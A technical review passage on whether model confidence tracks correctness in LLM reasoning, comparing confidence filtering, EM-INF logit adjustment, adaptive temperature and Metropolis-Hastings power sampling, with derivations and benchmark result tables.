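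Confidence may also track familiarity from training data. A model should be confident about a solution it has seen many times, and such a solution is often correct. Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty helped on LiveBench-Math, whose problems appeared after the model. But a new problem may still call for a familiar method, and none of these studies measured how closely each trace resembled the training data.

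### Confident errors

If a model reaches the same wrong answer 60% of the time, adding more traces to the vote makes that answer more likely to win. Using confidence scores can correct the result if the correct traces score higher, but it makes the error more likely if the model is most confident in a wrong approach.

Voting with only the most confident 10% of traces can give the wrong answer to a question that the plain vote gets right. Suppose 300 of 512 traces give the correct answer and 212 give a wrong one. If 30 of the 51 most confident traces give the wrong answer, the filtered vote is wrong. Fu and colleagues explain DeepConf's losses this way.

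A different confidence formula may not fix this. Fu and colleagues tried nine top-10% filters, which differ in the part of the trace they score and in how they combine the token scores. All nine were less accurate than the plain vote, by 4.7 to 8.8 points on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B and by 0.3 to 12.6 points on HMMT 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B. The cause seems to be the model's own probabilities on a few problems.

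Confidence also contains information that the vote count doesn't, though that information is sometimes misleading. If confidence only tracked agreement with the most common answer, the most confident traces would give that answer, and filtering would rarely change the result. But filtering helped DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, where the confident traces often favoured a correct minority answer, and hurt in the two cases above, where they favoured a wrong one.

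A same-question AUROC above 0.5 gives only limited assurance that filtering by confidence won't reduce accuracy. AUROC averages over all pairs of traces and all questions with both correct and incorrect answers, whereas the effect of a strict filter depends on the few highest-scoring traces for questions where the vote could change. Qwen3-8B had the best same-question AUROC of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, yet DeepConf reduced its accuracy on AIME 2025 more than any other model's.

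### When falling entropy means progress

A model's confidence is computed from its own probabilities, but correctness depends on facts outside the model. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) examines when the two should correlate. It studies the entropy of the final answer given the reasoning so far, rather than the next-token entropy used in most confidence scores.

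A fall in this entropy doesn't have to be good news. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each. After another step, it gives the correct answer 0.1 and one wrong answer 0.9. The entropy has fallen from 1.09 to 0.33, but the model has moved away from the truth. The assumption in the paper's title rules this out on average:

E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] > 0

Here δₖ is the fall in answer entropy at step k, and Δₖ is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer. The condition can hold even if some steps mislead, as long as steps that make the model more certain also make the correct answer more likely on average.

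Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that training determines whether the condition holds. In human solutions, each step narrows down the answer. They prove a version of the claim that a model that imitates such text closely enough will also write steps that are informative about its own answer. That answer may still be wrong. General pretraining text includes flawed arguments as well as sound ones, so imitation alone doesn't link the model's certainty to correctness. They expect training on correct solutions, or rewarding correct answers, to create that link, but they don't prove it.

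Testing the condition at every step would be too expensive, so they used a substitute. They sampled one trace per question, paused at regular points and generated 16 continuations from each to estimate the distribution of answers. They then computed the correlation within the trace between answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model became more certain as the correct answer became more likely. The table compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions:

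| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH algebra, base | MATH algebra, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Across these six pairs and four benchmarks, the tuned version had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. In a more direct test, the Gemma-2-2B base model's correlation rose from negative to positive as it was fine-tuned on worked GSM8K solutions. The Qwen base models are an exception to the argument, since their correlations on GSM8K were already high before instruction tuning.

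Another control shuffled the tokens of the reasoning before generating the continuations. On GSM8K, the correlations for four models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 before shuffling and from −0.13 to 0.02 after, so they depend on the content of the reasoning and not just its length. Answer entropy is evidently more sensitive to the reasoning than the token scores Kim and Kim tested, although shuffling single tokens also disrupts the reasoning more than reordering whole steps does.

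The correlation partly measures accuracy, which weakens the conclusion. It is positive when a trace settles on the right answer, because entropy falls as that answer becomes more likely, and negative when the trace settles on a wrong one. A model that gets more questions right will therefore tend to have a higher average correlation, and tuned models usually get more right. The low correlations on MATH may likewise mostly reflect how hard the problems were.

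One of the failures on MATH may also be an artefact. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. The experiment limited generation to 600 tokens, which is very short for such a model, and counted missing answers as a separate category. If more and more continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, more of them would be in that category, and entropy would fall along with the probability of the correct answer, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

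Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also report that answer entropy separates correct from incorrect traces well before the answer appears. But they have one trace per question, so they can only compare traces from different questions, and differences in question difficulty could explain the separation.

### What post-training does to calibration

These correlations show whether a model's certainty rises and falls when it should, but they don't measure calibration. A model can show a strong correlation and still be far too confident. Post-training can also change calibration without affecting selection. Doubling every logit, for example, would make the model more confident in a fixed set of traces without changing their ranking by logit gap.

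Overconfidence is a particular concern when training rewards confidence directly. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say their models are well calibrated overall, because confidence and accuracy rose together during training. A joint rise doesn't show calibration, since confidence could rise from 60% to 95% while accuracy rose only from 50% to 60%. The comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it includes no base models.

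### What a stronger test would need

A study can show that confidence tracks correctness only if it compares traces of the same question, adjusts for length and rules out the style of the text as the cause. Mallappa did the first two, but only with a small model on fairly easy problems. Zhou and colleagues used stronger models, compared traces of the same question and varied the types of token, but controlled for length only by using windows of fixed size. Kim and Kim altered the text or hid parts of it, which tests whether fluency explains the result but doesn't control for length.

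Liu and colleagues used a different control: they trained a network only on sequences of confidence values. The network can't check the solution because it doesn't receive the text. The confidence values may still reflect the difficulty of the question or, for short traces, their length.

The most informative test would use new questions, whose solutions the model is unlikely to have memorised, where its most common answer is wrong but some traces are right. Agreement with the majority would then favour the wrong answer. If the correct traces still had higher confidence scores than the incorrect ones after adjusting for length, confidence would provide information about correctness that voting can't.

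## How does adjusting the logits at each step lower entropy, and does it help?

A program can narrow the output distribution by changing the logits before it draws each token, instead of using the model's confidence to choose among traces. Agarwal and colleagues compare their version of this, EM-INF, with a simpler method that searches for a suitable temperature at each step. Both produce a single trace. In their tests the gains were mostly small, and the temperature search did better than EM-INF in mathematics on two of three models.

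### The EM-INF update

At each decoding step, EM-INF treats the network's logits as free parameters and applies 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent to them, each of which lowers the entropy of the softmax distribution a little. The procedure minimises max(H, δ), where H is the entropy and δ is a floor. When H reaches δ, the gradient becomes zero and the logits stop changing. Floors between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best. Without a floor, nearly all of the probability would usually end up on one token, and sampling would turn into greedy decoding. Adjusting 150,000 logits a few times takes far less computation than running a network with 7 billion weights.

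The update follows from the softmax. Raising logit i raises the probability of token i and lowers all the others:

∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) if j = i, and −pⱼpᵢ otherwise

Putting this into H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ gives

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, so the expression reduces to −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H). Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, with a step size η:

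zᵢ ← zᵢ + η pᵢ(log pᵢ + H)

The adjustment raises a token's logit if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and lowers it if the probability is below. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same threshold for training, where rewarding a token lowers the entropy only if the token's probability is above e^(−H).

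For example, five tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 have an entropy of 1.16, so the threshold is about 0.31 and only the most likely token's logit rises. With η = 1, the logits change by +0.387, −0.091, −0.115, −0.099 and −0.083. The least likely tokens have the lowest log-probabilities, but their logits change only modestly because the formula multiplies by pᵢ. The logit of a token with a probability of one in a million hardly changes.

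EM-INF never changes which token is most probable. The entropy H is the average of −log p over the distribution, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term, which is −log p for the most probable token. That token's probability is therefore at least e^(−H), so the adjustment never lowers its logit. Above e^(−H), the increase in the logit grows with the probability, so no other token's logit rises more. As a result, greedy decoding produces the same text with or without EM-INF, which is why Agarwal and colleagues sample from the adjusted distribution.

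The method can't lower the entropy when two tokens are exactly tied at a probability of 0.5 each. The adjustments to both logits are zero, so the entropy stays at 0.69, above the whole recommended range for the floor. Changing the temperature doesn't break the tie either.

### Adaptive temperature

At each step, the simpler method computes the entropy H, sets the target to the larger of αH and the floor δ, and searches for the temperature that reaches it. Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, so the method roughly halves the entropy at each uncertain step. If the entropy is already below the floor, the method changes nothing.

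The search is easy because a single distribution's entropy always rises with temperature, unless all tokens are equally likely. The program tries the midpoint of a range of temperatures, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of search during training, and reduces the computation by calculating entropy from only the 512 most likely tokens.

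The two methods can reach the same entropy and still leave different distributions. In this table, five EM-INF steps with η = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.56 both bring the entropy of the example down from 1.16 to 0.61:

| Original probability | Push for η = 1 | After five EM-INF steps | At temperature 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | +0.387 | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| 0.200 | −0.091 | 0.072 | 0.116 |
| 0.100 | −0.115 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
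| 0.060 | −0.099 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 0.040 | −0.083 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

EM-INF lowers the probability of the second most likely token more than temperature scaling does, but it leaves the least likely token almost three times as probable. In reasoning, the second most likely token is often a sensible alternative, while the very unlikely tokens include mistakes, so this difference seems to favour temperature scaling.

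Lowering the entropy at every step doesn't always lower the entropy over whole traces. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a two-token counterexample. The first token is a near-even choice, 0.51 to 0.49. The second token is also a near-even choice if the more likely first token is chosen, but almost certain otherwise. The entropy of the pair is 1.074 at a temperature of 1 and 1.053 at 0.5, but 1.077 at 0.1, because the low temperature makes sampling choose the more likely first token more often, and the token after it is uncertain.

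### Can EM-INF reorder the other tokens?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that EM-INF can change the order of the tokens, which temperature can't do. EM-INF sometimes lowers a token's logit less than that of the token ranked just above it, so a large enough step could swap the two. They suggest that this happens when the model is very uncertain, and that it probably improves reasoning on hard programming tasks.

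In the five-token example, the last two tokens could swap this way, with pushes of −0.099 and −0.083. But their logits start 0.405 apart and each unit of η closes only 0.017 of that gap, so swapping them in a single step requires an η of about 24. A step that large also raises the leader's logit by more than 9. When the two tokens swap, each has a probability of less than one in a million, so the sampler will almost never draw either.

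By the same arithmetic, two tokens can swap ranks in one step of plain gradient descent only if η is greater than e^(H+2), whatever their probabilities. That threshold is about 23.5 in the example and can never be less than 7.4, since entropy can't be negative. Taking many small steps doesn't avoid the limit. If the steps were infinitely small, two tokens would need to reach equal probabilities before they could cross, and they would then get identical updates and stay equal. Agarwal and colleagues' proof that tokens can be reordered relies on making η arbitrarily large.

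With a flatter distribution, the sampler could occasionally draw one of the swapped tokens. Suppose ten tokens have a probability of 0.098 each and two others have 0.012 and 0.008. Swapping the last two now takes an even larger step, with η around 81, but each still has a probability of about 0.1% afterward because no token is far enough ahead to take all the probability. Even so, both tokens were already unlikely, and the same step makes them less likely.

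Reordering is therefore a poor explanation for any gain from EM-INF, unless the steps are very large. This argument doesn't cover optimizers that rescale each logit's gradient separately, as the widely used Adam does, but even then reordering would affect the text only if it involved tokens that matter.

### Results in mathematics

The tests covered five sets of problems: 500 from MATH, 83 from the AMC contests, 90 from AIME, 272 university science problems known as Minerva Math, and 674 from OlympiadBench. The table gives the average of the five percentages. The number in brackets is the approximate number of problems solved out of 1,619, calculated from the percentages.

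| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, temperature 0.1 | 40.5 (777) | 44.2 (840) | 19.6 (386) |
| Greedy decoding | 40.8 (776) | 45.1 (834) | 19.6 (385) |
| Majority vote, 4 traces | 40.3 (781) | 45.4 (840) | 21.1 (413) |
| Adaptive temperature | 43.3 (805) | 45.3 (833) | 23.1 (422) |
| EM-INF | 42.0 (787) | 46.4 (849) | 21.7 (410) |

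Adaptive temperature has the best average for the two general-purpose models, and EM-INF has the best average for the model tuned for mathematics. The averages overstate both methods' gains, because AMC counts for a fifth of each average but has only 83 problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about two-thirds of each method's gain comes from AMC, where EM-INF solved four more problems than the unmodified model and adaptive temperature solved eight more.

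Counting every problem equally, EM-INF solved about 10 more problems than the unmodified version of one Qwen model, 9 more than the other, and 24 more than Llama. Adaptive temperature solved 28 and 36 more with the general-purpose models but 7 fewer with the mathematical one. If two equally good methods disagreed on 100 of the 1,619 problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 in the number solved. The Llama gains and adaptive temperature's gain with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore look less likely to be due to chance than EM-INF's gains with the Qwen models.

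The source of the gains is also unclear, because the unmodified model was already sampling at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a token half as probable as the most likely token is chosen about a thousand times less often. If the adjusted distributions were also sampled at 0.1, EM-INF had very little randomness left to remove. If they were sampled without further temperature scaling, an entropy floor of 0.1 to 0.5 would often have made EM-INF more random than the baseline it outperformed.

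Greedy decoding is the most useful comparison because sharpening becomes greedy decoding when taken to its limit. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which trains models with a penalty on entropy, reports greedy scores for a related reason. This training sharpens the distribution, so a score sampled at a fixed temperature mixes any real improvement with the effect of a lower temperature. Greedy scores avoid this because sharpening alone can't change which token is most likely. Any advantage EM-INF has over greedy decoding must therefore come from the randomness that remains, or from chance.

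A little randomness in sampling can help a model answer correctly. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how the chance of solving a question changes with temperature, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. It tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. Nearly every question had a single best temperature. For some questions it was zero, where the model's greedy answer was already right. For others the greedy answer was wrong, and the success rate rose to a peak at some positive temperature before falling. Many of the easier questions in this second group peaked just above zero.

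EM-INF and adaptive temperature may benefit from such questions. If so, a well-chosen fixed temperature might work as well. Agarwal and colleagues compare against only two fixed temperatures, 0 and 0.1. Orly and colleagues found that, for pass@k, a single temperature tuned to k recovered much of the benefit of the best possible mixture of temperatures. This suggests that a tuned fixed temperature is hard to beat, though that comparison didn't involve changing the temperature from token to token.

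### SciCode and physics

The best-known result for EM-INF comes from SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. Each main problem breaks down into subproblems, and a model gets credit for the main problem only if every part is correct. The test set has 65 main problems and 288 subproblems. These are the scores when the prompt included scientific background:

| Model and method | Subproblems solved (%) | Main problems solved (%) | Main problems solved, out of 65 |
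|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, unmodified | 25.4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Iterative refinement, 2 rounds | 24.7 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Adaptive temperature | 28.8 | 7.6 | 5 |
| EM-INF | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 12.3 | 8 |

The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 paper says that EM-INF lets the Qwen model match or exceed GPT-4o on SciCode. With EM-INF, the Qwen model solved only one more of the 65 main problems than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o is ahead by more than eight points on the subproblems, which are much more numerous. EM-INF solved two more main problems than adaptive temperature but did slightly worse on the subproblems, so the SciCode results don't support the idea that reordering gives EM-INF an edge. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EM-INF raised the subproblem score from 11.5% to 16.7%, compared with 13.4%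 for greedy decoding, but it solved one main problem while greedy decoding solved two.

The gains were most consistent in physics. On 372 semiconductor questions from the UGPhysics benchmark, EM-INF added 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4.5 for the mathematical Qwen model and 2.9 for Llama. Adaptive temperature added 2.4, 5.1 and 2.4 points for the same models, respectively.

All of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. The results don't show that EM-INF lets an open model match today's commercial systems, or that it helps models trained for long reasoning.

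### A second test of EM-INF

In *Spectral Logit Sculpting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested EM-INF as a baseline for their own method, using the same two Qwen models and sets of problems. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EM-INF averaged 40.3% in mathematics, compared with 40.5% for the unmodified model and 39.9% for greedy decoding. With the mathematical model, it averaged 44.2%, compared with 43.8% for both the unmodified model and greedy decoding.

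When the results are counted by problem instead of averaged, EM-INF solved about 9 more of the 1,619 problems than the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nearly the same gain as in the original tests. But it solved only about 2 more than greedy decoding. The physics gain disappeared, with the general-purpose model falling from 23.4% to 22.9% and the mathematical one from 19.1% to 17.5%. On 180 LeetCode programming problems, EM-INF raised the general-purpose model from 47.2% to 50.0%, compared with the rise from 47.2% to 51.7% that Agarwal and colleagues had measured.

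Small differences in set-up can change scores substantially on these benchmarks. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 41.0% of the AMC problems in one paper and 47.0% in the other. That difference of five problems is larger than EM-INF's gain on AMC in the original tests. Even greedy decoding, which should be repeatable, scored 44.6% in one and 41.0% in the other.

The second test may also have applied EM-INF only weakly. Li and colleagues took 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with an entropy floor of 0.3. With plain gradient descent, those steps would lower the entropy of the five-token example only from 1.16 to about 0.94, still well above the floor. They were also proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to search for EM-INF's best settings.

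The paper's own method changes the logits only when entropy is above 0.5. It keeps the top 512 logits from each of the last 16 steps, finds the main patterns of variation among them, then strengthens the part of the current logits that fits those patterns and weakens the rest. The method averaged 42.7% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Applying it at every step brought the average back down to 40.2%.

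### Where should a decoder intervene?

Newer methods disagree about which tokens to change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, intervene only where entropy is high. At those steps they run the model a second time with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to its input, and compare the two predictions:

log p̂ = 1.5 log p(normal input) − 0.5 log p(input with the error phrase)

The method shifts probability from tokens that the error phrase makes more likely to tokens that it makes less likely. Unlike EM-INF or temperature, this can change the most likely token, so it also affects greedy decoding. With greedy decoding and a threshold of 0.5, it raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's average over six benchmarks from 61.7% to 71.0% while altering about a fifth of the tokens. About a third of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where plain greedy decoding had fallen into repetition and scored 29.3%.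 The gains were smaller for stronger models. Qwen3-32B rose from 88.7% to 89.7% at its best threshold, which Yang and colleagues chose from results on the same benchmarks.

A more informative comparison used random sampling on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs. Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without intervention, 78.3% with intervention only at tokens where entropy was above 1.5, and 71.7% with intervention only at the other tokens.

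*ReSET* (2026) finds nearly the opposite for temperature. It studies reasoning models whose weights are compressed to four bits each, which makes the models faster but less accurate. Lowering the temperature at low-entropy tokens gave consistent gains. At high-entropy tokens, raising it moderately helped, but other changes did little good.

The two findings are compatible if the type of intervention matters. Sharpening at a confident step prevents occasional sampling errors, because the top token is usually right. The top token is less reliable at an uncertain step, and sharpening there only makes the model more likely to choose it. The second prediction in Yang and colleagues' method adds new information about which candidate to prefer. EM-INF changes the logits at uncertain steps without adding such information, which may be why its gains are small.

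Other methods look ahead. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(−αH), where H is the entropy of the text that would follow it. A positive α favours tokens with predictable continuations, and a negative α favours tokens with varied ones. The method can rank a less probable token above the most probable one, but it has to generate some of the continuations to do so. It reduces computation by ruling out tokens whose probability is too low for the adjustment to move them to the top.

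A decoder can also follow several options at an uncertain step and postpone the choice. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) explores more branches where entropy is high and decodes almost greedily where it is low, to approximate a wide search with fewer expansions. In *Entropy-Tree*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) branch only at uncertain positions and report better pass@k than with independently sampled traces. A system that returns a single answer would still need a way to choose among the branches.

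Entropy may not be the best signal for deciding when to adjust the logits, because high entropy can mean either that the model is failing to find a good continuation or that several are equally good. *Control the Temperature* (2025) trains a small classifier to decide at each token whether to sample at a high temperature or take the most likely token. On mathematical problems, it gave a better balance of quality and diversity than two entropy-based rules, though it needs training examples, which EM-INF and adaptive temperature do not. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that correct traces tend to have lower entropy than incorrect ones on easy problems sampled at a temperature of 1, but not necessarily on hard ones. Lowering entropy may therefore be least reliable on the hard problems for which Agarwal and colleagues recommend EM-INF.

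## How does sharpening whole answers differ from sharpening each token?

Lowering the temperature sharpens one next-token distribution at a time, whatever text might follow. In October 2025, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the distribution over whole traces instead. Their target is the power distribution:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

Here α is a number above 1, and the sum runs over every possible trace y′. If the model gives one trace three times the probability of another, the power distribution with α = 4 makes it 81 times as probable. Most of the tests described below use α = 4.

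### A sum of powers and a power of a sum

Sampling every token at a temperature of 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution, even though both raise each token's probability to the power α. Temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every token, while the power distribution rescales them only once, over complete traces.

Suppose a model writes traces of two tokens, and the first is either a or b. Only one token can follow a, which gives one trace with a probability of 0.40. Three equally likely tokens can follow b, which gives three traces with a probability of 0.20 each. Token b therefore has a probability of 0.60.

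With α = 2, the power distribution weights a first token by the sum of the squared probabilities of the traces that begin with it. That is 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 for b, so it prefers a. A temperature of 0.5 squares the sum instead, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.60² = 0.36 for b, so it prefers b. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

| | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
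|---|---|---|---|
| The trace that begins with a | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Each trace that begins with b | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| All three traces that begin with b | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Lowering the temperature has made the model's most probable trace less probable. Greedy decoding would never produce it, because it always starts with b.

Karan and Du give a general condition for this reversal. Suppose one token has probability ε and a single continuation, and another has a higher probability ε′ split evenly over N continuations. The power distribution prefers the first token if ε is greater than ε′/N^(1−1/α). In the example, this threshold is 0.60/√3, or 0.35. If b had two continuations of 0.30 instead of three of 0.20, the threshold would be 0.42, and both methods would prefer b.

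Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a later paper with the same main title, prove that the two methods can produce almost entirely different traces even when every trace has two tokens. For instance, suppose the first token is *a* with probability 1/11 and *b* with probability 10/11. Only one token can follow *a*, while 100 equally likely tokens can follow *b*. With α = 4, temperature sampling picks *a* first about once in 10,000 draws, while sampling from the power distribution picks it first 99% of the time.

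For reasoning, the hope is that the power distribution avoids first steps that look likely but don't lead to any one highly likely answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model adding 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55% of the time, so the model is right 71% of the time overall. A temperature of 0.25 makes it guess more often, and its accuracy rises only to 74%. The power distribution with α = 4 favours the planned solution and is right 86% of the time.

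However, the same arithmetic can favour an error that the model always phrases the same way over a correct solution that it could phrase in many ways. Suppose that in the two-token example the trace beginning with a is wrong, and the three beginning with b are different wordings of the right answer. The power distribution then lowers accuracy from 60% to 43%, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 69%.

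### Sampling by repeated revision

A program can easily compute p(y | x)^α for any one trace. To turn that into a probability, it would have to divide by the sum of the same quantity over all traces. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ traces of ten tokens alone. Sampling token by token doesn't avoid the problem, because the weight of each next token depends on every way the text could continue.

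Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from 1950s physics that needs only the ratio between two probabilities, so the unknown sum cancels. It starts with one trace and keeps proposing revisions:

1. Extend the trace by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a position anywhere in the trace so far, with equal chances. Keep the text before it and sample the rest again.
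3. Accept the new version with probability A, given below. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1. Stop when the trace is finished or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The q terms correct for the fact that step 2 proposes some traces more often than others.

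This rule is simpler when the program samples revisions at a temperature of 1/α. Let Sₜ be the sum of p(j)^α over all tokens j at step t. It equals 1 if one token has all the probability, and it is close to 0 if the probability is widely spread. The tokens' own probabilities cancel, so A is the product of the Sₜ values over the new ending divided by the same product over the old ending, capped at 1. Each product is a confidence score for its ending. The sampler always accepts a revision whose next-token distributions were more concentrated overall, and sometimes accepts one whose distributions were less so.

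In the two-token example, S for the second token is 1 after a and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after b. The acceptance rule therefore always accepts a proposed revision from b to a, but accepts one from a to b only a third of the time. Temperature sampling proposes a with probability 0.31 and b with probability 0.69. The acceptance rule shifts the long-run shares to 0.57 and 0.43, the same as in the power distribution.

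With enough revisions, the sampler reaches the power distribution from any starting trace, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the trace. Building the trace in blocks helps because each round of revisions starts from text that the sampler has already improved.

### Results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO models trained on the MATH training problems. MATH500 is a subset of the MATH test problems, so it is close to GRPO's training data, unlike HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests, and its score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4-turbo rates above its own, adjusted for answer length.

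| Model and method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unmodified | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
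| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, unmodified | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, and it beat GRPO on HumanEval for all three models. The largest gap, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO hardly improved that model's math and made its programming worse. Low temperature alone beat GRPO by 45 points.

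Low temperature is a more useful baseline than the unmodified model, because it needs no extra computation. On MATH500, it alone achieved between three-fifths and four-fifths of the improvement that sharpening whole traces made over the unmodified model. Compared with low temperature, sharpening whole traces added 3.0 to 7.8 points on MATH500, 6.1 to 14.7 on HumanEval and 1.5 to 7.1 on GPQA-Diamond, where 1.5 points is three questions. On AlpacaEval, it helped two models and slightly hurt the third.

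The sampler is not very sensitive to its settings. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at α = 4 and was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more. Making two revisions per block instead of none added 3 to 4 points, going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4, and revisions beyond ten changed little.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off as k grew. Power sampling's pass@k was higher for every k above 1 and eventually matched the unmodified model's. The difference was less clear on HumanEval, where GRPO stayed ahead of the unmodified model until k reached 16. Karan and Du suggest this is because many different programs can pass the same tests.

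### The cost of revising

A revision regenerates half of the current trace on average, so the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trace's length. For a trace of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N revisions per block, Karan and Du estimate the total as NT²/(4B). Their traces on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, which gives 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This estimate leaves out the first draft and some smaller terms. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use a fuller formula for the multiple, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which gives about 12 for the same settings.

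The multiple rises with answer length. The fuller formula gives about 43 times the tokens of ordinary sampling at 3,072 tokens, and nearly 400 times at 30,000, which a long reasoning trace can reach, if the block size stays the same. Karan and Du point out that sampling this way takes about as much compute as generating the traces for one pass of GRPO training over the same questions. But training is done once, while power sampling needs extra compute for every new question.

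Metropolis-Hastings is also slow, because its revisions have to run one after another. Azizi and colleagues prove that with ten revisions per block, it takes at least six times as long as ordinary sampling, even if it revises only the latest block.

### Estimating where each token leads

Ji and colleagues avoid revisions by estimating in advance how good each option's continuations will be. In January 2026 they showed that the power distribution's weight for a next token v has two factors:

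weight(v) = p(v)^α × ζ(v)

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α uses only the first factor. The second, ζ(v), is the sum of p(continuation | v)^α over every possible continuation. In the two-token example with α = 2, ζ is 1 for a and 1/3 for b, so the weights are 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 and 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12, as before.

The sum equals the average of p(continuation | v)^(α−1) over continuations that the model samples, so a program can estimate it from a few samples. Scalable Power Sampling takes the 8 most likely candidates at a step, samples 8 continuations of each, and picks a candidate according to the estimated weights. To save time, the version Ji and colleagues tested looks ahead in blocks of 192 tokens instead of at every token.

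Dividing one noisy estimate by a sum of others gives a biased result. Ji and colleagues reduce the bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction that recomputes the estimate with each sampled continuation left out in turn. The bias then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of continuations, rather than to the number itself. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average. The correction doesn't remove the noise, which can be large. With α = 4, the estimate averages cubed probabilities, so a continuation whose log-probability is 5 higher than another's counts over three million times as much.

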